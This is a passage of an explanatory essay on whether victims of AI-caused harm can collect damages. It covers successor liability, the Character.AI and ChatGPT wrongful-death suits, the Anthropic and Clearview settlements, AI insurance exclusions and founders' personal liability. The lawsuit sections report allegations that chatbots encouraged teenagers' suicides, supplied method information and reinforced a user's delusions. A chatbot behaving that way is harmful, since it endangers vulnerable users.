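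California has a further exception for manufacturers. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name, with the same equipment and most of the same staff. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable because the purchase had helped destroy Ray's remedy against the original maker, the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries, and a buyer who benefited from the old company's good name should also take responsibility for its defective products. Most states have declined to follow this decision.

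These exceptions are most useful against owners who close a company after an accident and reopen the same business under a new company. They work less well when an unrelated company buys the business at a fair price, since the seller receives the money and creditors can collect from the seller. In a bankruptcy, the court can also approve a sale "free and clear" of many claims against the seller.

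Some recent AI deals do not look like purchases. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character Technologies, the start-up behind the chatbot service Character.AI, and hired its two founders and part of its research team. The start-up kept its debts and stayed in business, so a court would have difficulty calling Google its continuation. But if a start-up paid most of the license money to its shareholders and then could not pay its victims, the victims could try to recover those payments as fraudulent transfers.

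### Why did a grieving mother sue Google?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024.

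The license deal came six months after Setzer's death, so Garcia's case against Google concerned its earlier conduct. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on the technology behind AI chatbots before starting the company (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Garcia alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and later supplied the start-up with computing power, despite knowing that the technology was dangerous.

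In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. Unlike most courts that had considered software before, she allowed product liability claims over the app's design. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of the app, and for aiding and abetting the start-up's wrongdoing. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that Google could be liable if Garcia proved them.

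Google, the start-up and both founders settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms, so nobody outside the settlement knows whether Google paid anything, or how much. No appeals court reviewed the theories against Google. Still, the ruling gave Garcia a defendant that could certainly have paid a large judgment.

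Families have also sued Microsoft alongside OpenAI. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued both companies in California. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions, and that Microsoft approved the release of a new version in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI would not make it liable, so the estate has to show that Microsoft itself did something wrong, as the government had to in *Bestfoods*.

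The estate also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongful acts, so a victim can sue a founder who personally made a careless decision. But the founder can then rely on the exemptions that protect individuals' assets from creditors.

Even a successful claim against a rich company may not cover all of a victim's losses. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awards $20 million and assigns 80 percent of the fault to a bankrupt start-up and 20 percent to its rich supplier, the supplier owes $4 million and the other $16 million may go unpaid. California makes each defendant liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

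### Who controls the claims in a bankruptcy?

When a company files for bankruptcy, its victims can lose control of some of these claims. A claim that would benefit every creditor, such as one to recover a fraudulent transfer, normally belongs to the bankruptcy estate, and the trustee decides whether to pursue it for all creditors.

Having a bankruptcy trustee control the claim can help victims who could not afford to sue on their own, but the trustee can also settle a claim they would have preferred to pursue. Emoral made diacetyl, a flavoring chemical that workers blamed for lung disease, and sold much of its business to another company before going bankrupt. The trustee settled with the buyer and released the estate's claims. People who said the chemical had injured them then sued the buyer, arguing that it was a continuation of Emoral. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that this claim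 had belonged to the estate, so the trustee had already released it.

A victim's claim that a parent company was itself negligent is different, because it depends on the parent's conduct toward that victim. Victims normally keep such claims, and rich companies have tried two ways of using a bankruptcy to deal with the claims.

The first is the "Texas two-step", which uses a Texas law that allows a company to divide itself in two. One half gets the valuable business, and the other gets the liabilities and files for bankruptcy. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used this method on its subsidiary facing tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder caused cancer. A new company, LTL Management, took on the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy, which stopped the lawsuits against it. The bankruptcy court also paused talc suits against Johnson & Johnson, which had not filed for bankruptcy.

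Johnson & Johnson had agreed to help fund LTL up to about $61.5 billion to show that it was not cheating the claimants. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. LTL replaced the agreement with a weaker one and filed again, and a bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case that July. In 2025 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected a third attempt by another Johnson & Johnson company. He objected to how the company had counted claimants' votes and to releases that would have protected companies outside the bankruptcy.

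After these rulings, if a rich parent funds the new company generously, a court may find that the company does not need bankruptcy. If the parent provides too little, the claimants can attack the division as a fraudulent transfer. Other courts have been more tolerant. Georgia-Pacific gave its asbestos liabilities to a new company, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in 2017, and the federal appeals court there has let the case continue.

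The second method is a release. The Sackler family, who owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, took about $11 billion out of the company in the decade or so before it went bankrupt. The Sacklers did not file for bankruptcy, but they offered to return up to $6 billion under a plan that would also have ended opioid lawsuits against them, even for victims who objected. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not authorize a plan to release owners who have not filed for bankruptcy without the claimants' consent. Asbestos cases have their own statute and can work differently.

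The dissenters warned that the decision would deprive victims of a settlement that most of them supported. The Sacklers then agreed to contribute more, and in November 2025 a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, which released the family only from the claims of people who consented. Victims in other cases will not necessarily gain from the ruling, but it prevents the owners of a bankrupt AI company from using its bankruptcy to end claims against themselves over the victims' objections, except perhaps where the claims belong to the estate.

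### Applying the routes to the AI group

The service company in the earlier example has a $170 million shortfall. We first assume that the investors have run the group carefully, with separate accounts, written contracts and fair prices.

| Route | Assets it could reach | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce the veil to the investors | Their personal wealth, including their shares | Fails |
| Treat the three companies as one business | The weights and any value in the chips above the loan | Probably fails |
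| Sue the model company for negligence | The weights | The best chance, if its staff trained or tested the model |
| Sue the chip company | Any value in the chips above the loan | Probably fails, since it only rented out computers |
| Undo transfers by the service company | Money it paid out without getting fair value | Fails if the prices were fair |
| Pursue a replacement service company | Its cash and future income | Good chance if it is the same business under a new name |

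The negligence claim is the most promising because it does not depend on how the investors kept their books. The victims would need to show that the model company carelessly trained the agent or skipped tests that a reasonable developer would have run, and that this caused their injuries. If they succeeded and the law made the model company liable for the whole loss, its weights could cover the shortfall, provided the weights kept their value.

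If the law instead limited the model company to its share of the fault, and a jury set that share at 40 percent, the model company would owe $80 million. With the service company's $30 million, the victims would collect $110 million in total.

Victims would have a much stronger case against a carelessly run group. If the three companies shared staff and a bank account and ignored their own contracts, the victims could argue, as Walkovszky did, that the companies were one business. Courts in the pooled studies pierced the veil to reach sister companies in 14 of 40 cases, so the claim would be serious but far from certain to succeed.

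The prices that companies in the group charge each other matter too. Suppose that in each of the last three years, the service company had paid the model company $50 million more than the license was worth, and that these payments left the service company with far too little money for the risks of its business. A court could order the model company to return the $150 million. Together with the $30 million, that would pay the victims 90 cents on the dollar. If the service company were in bankruptcy, the trustee would bring this claim and could settle it for less.

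The victims would have the most trouble if the service company employed all the researchers and did all the testing, while the model company had no staff and had owned the weights from the start. The model company would have made few decisions that anyone could call negligent, and there would be no earlier transfer of the weights to undo. The victims could still argue that the model company was a sham, since a business rarely needs a separate company with no employees to hold its most valuable property. But a court that followed *Walkovszky* would want evidence of how the investors had run the companies, and it might find that they had honored every contract.

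## Could today's AI developers and their insurers pay?

Clearview AI could not afford to settle a privacy case in cash. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and later raised more than $75 billion on the stock market. Neither company could pay for a loss as large as the coronavirus pandemic, and insurers are unlikely to cover the shortfall.

### Clearview's victims become shareholders

Clearview copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces a tool for searching them by face. People in the photographs sued, many of them under an Illinois privacy law that allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If a million Illinois residents had won $1,000 each, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, but a January 2024 valuation put the company's worth at about $225 million.

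Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the case, reported that Clearview could not pay a judgment of many millions of dollars and might run out of money before a trial ended. The two sides therefore agreed to a settlement that gave the class a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the 2024 valuation. The class receives money if Clearview lists on a stock exchange, is sold or goes into liquidation. A court-appointed representative can instead sell the stake or demand, by September 2027, 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. If Clearview took in $20 million a year for two and a half years, the revenue option would bring in $8.5 million, much less than the stake's estimated value.

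The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the settlement did not guarantee the class any particular sum or require Clearview to change its practices. The class members would also profit only if the business they had sued did well. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement anyway in March 2025. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had stopped Clearview from selling its database to most private companies.

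The settlement may well have been the best the class could get, but it made the class a shareholder instead of a creditor. The class would therefore be paid only after Clearview's lenders and suppliers, and after anyone who later wins a judgment against the company. In return, it can gain if Clearview grows, which a creditor with a fixed claim cannot.

Clearview avoided paying in full because it owned too little, not because it had an exemption or a separate subsidiary. Its location has also protected it. Privacy regulators in several European countries have fined it, including the Dutch regulator, which imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. Clearview says it has no place of business in the European Union and that the Dutch decision is unenforceable. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

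### Anthropic pays the authors

Anthropic's copyright case was far larger, and the company paid in cash. A group of authors sued in 2024 over Anthropic's use of pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2026) reports that a trial over damages was due in December 2025, and that damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

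Anthropic settled a copyright suit for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected objections that the sum was too small. By then, authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books, AP (2026) reported. The court set aside roughly $101.5 million, about 7 percent of the fund, for the class's lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

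The settlement shows that a frontier laboratory can pay a very large claim, but not that Anthropic could have paid everything the authors might have won. American copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 books, the minimum would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic had raised $13 billion shortly before it settled. If a jury had awarded anything close to the maximum, the company would probably have had to raise a great deal more money or file for bankruptcy.

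That possibility also affected the bargaining. Anthropic told an appeals court that the threat of such damages put it under "inordinate pressure" to settle. The authors also had a reason to compromise, because a verdict that bankrupted Anthropic would have left them competing with its other creditors. The deal let Anthropic pay in installments over two years from the preliminary approval in September 2025, so full payment depended on Anthropic staying solvent until the last installment.

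*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the whole settlement. Anthropic could pay the rest because investors were eager to give it money. A small developer with the same insurance policies and library of pirated books could not have done so.

### The deaths that families blame on ChatGPT

The suits against OpenAI involve much worse injuries than the authors suffered, but so far the likely damages are smaller. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on one day, four of them over deaths. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued in December, and other families followed in 2026.

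OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. It argues that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help. The suits were still at an early stage at the start of 2026, so there was no verdict from which to estimate what a jury might award.

If ten families each won $50 million from OpenAI, the company would owe $500 million, more than its insurance reportedly covers. But in early 2026 OpenAI announced investments of more than $100 billion, some of which investors were to pay later. It could pay the families with about half a percent of that money.

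The number of claims could grow, however. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT harmed them, and presumably most of them would never have a legal claim. But if only one in a thousand won a judgment of $20 million, OpenAI would owe $24 billion, compared with the $34 billion it reportedly spent in 2025.

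Based on these numbers, families who win against OpenAI will probably be able to collect, at least while there are only dozens of suits. Proving liability is a much bigger obstacle for them than collecting. The same families would have much more trouble collecting if the chatbot had come from a start-up with $5 million in the bank.

### How much money does Anthropic have?

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering, which lets readers compare a leading developer's means with the size of a catastrophe.

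Anthropic's prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but only $693 million of that loss came from running the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the rest came from revaluing notes, a type of loan that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss. The revaluation used no cash, and the company's cash flow for the half year was positive.

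The third quarter was similar. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's revenue at just under $17 billion, or about $184 million a day. Less than two minutes of that revenue would cover the $200,000 owed to the two patients in the pharmacy example.

For larger claims, cash matters more than revenue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion in October. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives $146.6 billion, but that includes an unused credit line. This credit may not be available to pay victims, because banks usually attach conditions that let them refuse to lend once a borrower is in serious trouble.

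The offering in November then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, Anthropic planned to sell 97 percent of the shares itself. Existing shareholders would sell the rest and keep the proceeds. If they sold as many shares as planned, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would have brought its cash to roughly $210 billion.

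Friedman doubted in 2025 that any single AI firm could cover a loss as large as Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion. A year later, Anthropic could have paid that much in cash if nobody else had a claim on the money.

### Other claims on the cash

Many others have claims on Anthropic's money. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud service alone is about $121 billion, nearly as much as Hurricane Katrina cost.

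Anthropic owes most of the money under these commitments only as it receives the service, so they are not ordinary debts. They will still use up the cash, and a tort suit can take years. The $210 billion may not still be there when a court enters judgment for someone injured today.

The commitments could also leave less for victims if Anthropic goes bankrupt. In Chapter 11, a company can keep the contracts it wants by continuing to pay for them, and reject the others. Suppliers whose contracts it rejects become unsecured creditors for their losses and share what remains with the victims. They can reduce those losses by renting the computers to someone else, so their claims would come to much less than $895 billion. Anthropic has also promised some customers unlimited indemnities for certain losses, so those customers may have claims too.

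Suppose that Anthropic has $210 billion in cash, that its suppliers would lose $300 billion if it closed, and that its other assets are worthless. The table leaves out insurance and legal costs.

| Victims' losses | Share paid if victims are the only creditors | Share paid if suppliers also claim $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (the authors' settlement) | 100% | 100%, since the company would stay in business |
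| $125 billion (Katrina) | 100% | 49% |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic) | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Victims of a Katrina-sized disaster would lose more than $60 billion to the suppliers. For a pandemic-sized loss, the suppliers would make little difference, because there would be so little money compared with what the victims are owed.

### What about a company worth $1.75 trillion?

The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The shares belong to the shareholders, and limited liability stops victims from taking them, so a market value fourteen times $125 billion doesn't show that the company could pay that amount.

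Market value also changes quickly. The shares opened that morning at $111.50, and the company's value passed $2 trillion at one point, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). By the close, the company had lost about $250 billion of that value, twice the cost of Katrina, even though its AI had not caused a disaster.

A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares, as Anthropic did in November. But to pay victims, it would need to sell shares just after a catastrophe. Investors would expect lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so they would offer much less for each share. If the claims were large enough, they would offer nothing. Say a developer's business is worth $500 billion after an accident and it owes victims $600 billion. If investors put in another $50 billion, the company would have $550 billion,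 which is still less than it owes, so the new shares would be worthless.

The price need not fall that far. BP lost about half of its market value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. But it still had oil to sell, and it paid costs that it eventually estimated at around $65 billion. An AI company that kept its customers could similarly pay victims out of future profits.

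### When victims take over the business

If a company can't pay its creditors, its old shareholders usually lose their shares in a Chapter 11 case, and the creditors, including victims, can receive new ones. Victims can then have a claim on the company's future profits as well as its cash, but their shares will reflect what the business is worth after the accident.

PG&E, a California utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of deadly wildfires. Its share price had fallen by about 90 percent since the autumn of 2017. Its bankruptcy plan created a trust for the victims and promised it $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares. The shares were worth less than planned when the trust received them, but they later recovered. By 2024 the trust was paying victims about 70 percent of their approved claims. The victims waited years and bore the risk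 of the stock market, but they did much better than the Sandy Hook families have so far.

PG&E's victims had some advantages that an AI developer's victims would lack. Millions of Californians had to keep buying electricity from PG&E, and its power lines stayed in place during the bankruptcy. Anthropic's customers could switch to another company's model within days, and its engineers could leave for competitors, especially if a bankruptcy wiped out their shares. Victims might be left with model weights that a regulator had banned or that newer models had surpassed during the bankruptcy case.

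On the other hand, a harmful product may be only a small part of an AI company's business. If one faulty agent injured thousands of people but businesses still wanted the company's coding tools, creditors would have good reason to keep the company running. The victims' compensation would then depend on whether customers blamed only the agent or the whole company.

Even if a catastrophe had no effect at all on Anthropic's value, $1.75 trillion would cover only 11 percent of a $16 trillion loss.

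### What a liability policy pays

Insurance can bring in money from outside the company. Under a liability policy, an insurer agrees to pay damages that the policyholder owes to others, up to a limit. Policies usually have one limit for each accident and another for the whole year. Large companies buy several policies in layers, with the second insurer paying once the first has reached its limit.

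Many policies also give the insurer a duty to defend, so it must hire and pay for lawyers even if the claim is groundless. Under a standard general liability policy, the insurer pays these legal costs on top of the policy limit, and its duty ends once it has paid out the full limit in settlements or judgments. Under many professional liability policies, legal costs come out of the limit. If a company has a $5 million policy of this kind and $2 million goes to its defense, victims with a $10 million judgment can collect only $3 million from the insurer.

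Insurance is particularly useful to victims when the company is broke. Under standard general liability policies, the insurer's obligations continue even if the policyholder goes bankrupt, and the money normally goes to the people with covered claims, not to the company's bank. If the pharmacy-software company had held a $1 million policy that covered the accident, the two patients would have received their full $200,000 instead of a tenth of it.

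But the policy might not have covered the accident. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but policies sold to technology companies often exclude mistakes in professional services. Technology companies usually buy a separate "errors and omissions" policy for those mistakes, but many of these policies exclude bodily injury. Both policies could therefore exclude a patient's injury from faulty software, even if neither has a specific exclusion for AI.

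Liability policies usually exclude intentional harm. California goes further and bars insurance for willful acts and punitive damages. If a California jury found that a developer had knowingly released a dangerous chatbot, and most of the award was punitive, the victim's family would have to collect most of the money from the developer rather than its insurer.

Cover also depends on when the accident happens or the claim is made. An "occurrence" policy covers accidents that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later, while a "claims-made" policy covers claims made during the year. Errors and omissions policies are usually claims-made. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the developer can therefore be left without cover for a mistake it made before the renewal but does not yet know about.

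### What cover do the big developers have?

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims, and OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the business it covers.

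A captive insurer adds no outside money, because the developer supplies its capital. It could still help victims if the law required it to keep that money for their claims, since the developer could no longer spend it on computers. If the developer could withdraw the money at any time, the captive would protect victims little better than money in the developer's own savings account.

Anthropic's prospectus states that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Sellers also mentions the rising cost of insuring the company's directors and officers. That insurance mainly protects them, and sometimes the company, against shareholder suits and does little for someone injured by a product.

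For these developers, ordinary liability insurance is small compared with their own cash. Three hundred million dollars is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's estimated $210 billion. Insurance matters far more for small developers and for the businesses that use their products, but those companies may find it harder to get.

### The new exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Such policies could still cover an AI accident, which insurers call "silent" cover. Silent cover for cyberattacks has already caused insurers trouble. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and cost the drug company Merck an estimated $1.4 billion. Merck claimed under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the war exclusion applied because Russia was behind the attack, but New Jersey's courts ruled for Merck.

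Since 2025, insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time.

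Verisk's forms may affect more businesses, because much of the American insurance industry uses its standard wording for general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to policies for finished products. Each insurer decides whether to add an exclusion to a given policy, so the forms alone do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

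Verisk's exclusions apply to systems that learn from data and create content such as text, images or code. That clearly includes a chatbot, but probably not a program that only matches faces, like Clearview's. Berkley's much broader definition also covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include Clearview's program and much ordinary business software.

Courts often read "arising out of" broadly in insurance policies, so an AI exclusion might apply even if AI played only a minor role. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer has a severe allergic reaction and sues. The waiter also failed to check, so the restaurant may well have been negligent even without the chatbot. But the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI and refuse to pay anything. Courts usually interpret unclear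 exclusions narrowly, so the restaurant could argue that it is still covered.

### Cover for developers and cover for users

The restaurant is an AI user, and the company that built its chatbot is an AI developer. They have different insurance problems, but news reports often treat them as the same.

An exclusion in the restaurant's policy matters because the restaurant probably has few assets. Before the exclusion, the customer could have collected from the restaurant's insurer. Afterward, the customer must either hope that the restaurant can pay or prove that the developer was at fault. A small developer may have no more assets than the restaurant.

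AI exclusions in liability insurance could therefore leave more people unpaid even if every frontier laboratory stayed rich. They affect thousands of hotels, clinics and accountants that have never trained a model and whose insurance used to pay for their mistakes.

Some insurers, by contrast, sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It pays when an AI product performs worse than it did in initial tests, and it can cover damages owed to customers and other people. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for companies that pass. For businesses that build their own generative models, AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber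 policies that covers problems such as tampering with training data.

These policies might work well for the pharmacy-software company but still leave some patients unpaid. If its agent gets one prescription in 10,000 wrong, the same rate as in testing, a policy that pays only if performance declines may not pay a patient who receives a wrong dose. The new specialist policies also pay tens of millions of dollars at most, enough for a handful of serious injuries but far below what OpenAI or Anthropic could owe.

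### Why are insurers reluctant?

Insurers set prices using past losses, and they have few to draw on for AI. They have more than a century of records on car crashes, but the first wrongful-death suits over chatbots date from 2024. AI models also change every few months, so records for an old model may be of little use in predicting losses from its successor. An insurer at Mosaic told the Financial Times that the outputs of large language models were too much of a "black box" to insure.

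Unclear law makes insurance for AI developers harder to price. Courts have not settled when a developer is liable, or how to divide liability between the developer and a business that uses its model. Until they do, an insurer cannot predict what it will pay in claims, and it may also have to pay lawyers to argue these questions.

The most serious problem is that AI losses may be correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost always between 70 and 130. It can charge each business $13,000, collect $130 million, and almost always have enough to pay the claims.

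Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it causes a loss at every one of them. The average yearly loss is still $100 million. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and then face $10 billion of claims at once. At $130 million a year in premiums, it would need about 77 years to collect that much. If it cannot hold $10 billion in reserve, it may go bankrupt and leave both the businesses and their victims unpaid.

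An executive at Aon, the broker that OpenAI used, told the Financial Times he thought insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

More data and clearer law should make insurers more willing to cover individual accidents, as happened with cyber insurance. Better data and law will help much less with correlated losses, where the problem is the size of the worst case. Insurers can reduce their exposure by covering fewer users of the same model or by lowering coverage limits, but either leaves more of the loss uninsured.

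### A loss too big for the insurance industry

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company thinks insurers may also lack the necessary expertise.

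Shareholders may sue over risks that a prospectus left out, so companies have a reason to include frightening warnings. The passage is therefore weak evidence that such an incident is likely, but its claim about capacity is easy to check. American property and casualty insurers, which sell most liability insurance, had a combined surplus of a little over $1 trillion at the end of 2024. The surplus is what remains after they set aside money for claims they already expect, and it also has to back their policies for homeowners and drivers.

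Private insurers paid around $40 billion for losses from Hurricane Katrina and survived. Most of that money came from policies that homeowners and businesses had bought to protect their own property, so they didn't have to prove that anyone else was at fault. Victims of an AI disaster might also recover some of their losses from their own insurers, unless their policies excluded AI. Liability insurers would have struggled to pay $40 billion on behalf of one company, because no insurer would have sold a single company that much cover.

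No arrangement of insurance policies could cover a loss on the scale of the pandemic. If American property and casualty insurers paid out their entire surplus and Anthropic added its estimated $210 billion, victims who had lost $16 trillion would receive about eight cents on the dollar.

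## Where does the comparison with landed estates hold, and where does it fail?

An English landowner, a Texan with an expensive house, and investors who keep an AI model's weights in a separate company can all enjoy wealth that their victims cannot take. But very different rules protect them, and an AI company cannot use the ones that protect a homeowner.

### Only people have homesteads

In 2012 Maritsa DeJesus was injured on Florida land owned by A.M.J.R.K. Corp., a company whose president and only shareholder was Altagracia Guillen. While DeJesus's lawsuit was pending, someone recorded a deed meant to transfer the land to Guillen, who later moved in with her children. DeJesus won $390,649.64, but the trial judge decided that the land had become Guillen's homestead and that DeJesus could not force a sale.

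A Florida appeals court reversed that decision in *DeJesus v. A.M.J.R.K. Corp* (Judge Sleet, 2018). The state constitution exempts property "owned by a natural person," and the company still owned the land because the deed was defective. Guillen's shares gave her no title to it. Limited liability protected Guillen's own property from DeJesus, but it also meant she could not treat the company's land as hers.

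A Florida bankruptcy court read the constitution the same way in *James Michael Carvajal* (2024). Texas takes a similar view of residents who own shares in a housing cooperative rather than their homes, according to Ezel's *TX JM-612 December 31, 1986*. In Minnesota, however, Judge Crippen let a couple claim a homestead exemption in 1984 on land they had assigned to their family farm corporation. That exception would not help an AI laboratory, because its data centers are not anyone's home.

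### When is a founder personally liable?

Exemptions can matter in a case against an AI company if the victim also wins a judgment against an individual. In the Texas Supreme Court case *Keyes v. Weller* (2024), Justice Lehrmann explained that people are personally liable for torts they commit while acting for a company, even if they own it. The two owners of an aircraft-parts business had allegedly lied to a new employee about his pay, and the court let him sue them for fraud without piercing the corporate veil.

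Negligence is harder to prove against an officer in Texas, because the victim must show that the officer owed them a duty of care separate from the company's. Lehrmann gives the example of an employee who carelessly causes a crash while driving for work. A chief executive who approved an AI model after rushed tests could argue that only the company had a duty to test it.

California's Supreme Court took a broader view in *Frances T. v. Village Green* (1986). The directors of a condominium association had made a resident turn off the outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court held that the directors could be personally liable for their own negligence.

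That matters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because many of the suits over ChatGPT are in California. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Altman as a defendant.

Kristie Carrier filed another suit that June over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), she alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and that months of safety testing were squeezed into a week. She has not yet proved this, but if she does, she will have a better claim against him than if he had merely run the company.

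Megan Garcia made similar claims about the founders of Character.AI. She alleged that they had personally coded much of its model and then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company." In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave her time to gather evidence on whether it had jurisdiction over the founders. The parties settled in January 2026, before the court ruled on whether the founders were liable.

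Investors are harder to sue than founders. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* names ten unidentified investors as defendants, and Fortune (2025) reported that Suzanne Adams's estate had also sued unnamed investors. But owning shares does not by itself make someone a company's agent, as Lehrmann points out, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the investors themselves did something wrong.

If someone publishes model weights under his own name, without a company, a victim would have to sue him personally. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on products liability, so the victim would probably have to prove negligence. Open licenses usually disclaim all liability, but a disclaimer does not normally bind a stranger who never accepted the license. If the publisher works alone, forming a company might not help him much either, because it would protect him from liability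 for employees' mistakes but not for his own.

### The founder's house and shares

Suppose a founder in Austin owns a $3 million house, $1 million in retirement accounts, $2 million in other investments and 40 percent of his AI company. He carelessly approves a dangerous agent, and a victim wins a $20 million judgment against him personally. Texas law lets him keep the house and the retirement accounts, but not the other investments or the shares. In California he would also lose most of the house's value, because the state exempts at most a little over $700,000.

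However, the shares may be of little use to the victim. The company will usually be liable for the founder's mistake, and if it is healthy, it can pay her itself. If it cannot pay her, its shares are probably worthless.

The founder's shares matter more if they are in a different company. In the invented AI group, a 40 percent stake in the model company would be worth $240 million on paper, more than the $170 million that the victims of the service company's agent could not collect. If the victims won a judgment against a founder with that stake, they could take his shares, though not the weights directly. They might have to sell the shares at a low price, because few people want a minority stake in a private company. If the model company were a limited liability company instead of a corporation, many states would give the victims only a right to any profits it chose to distribute. This method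 of reaching the model company's value is an inference from general rules, and no AI case appears to have tested it.

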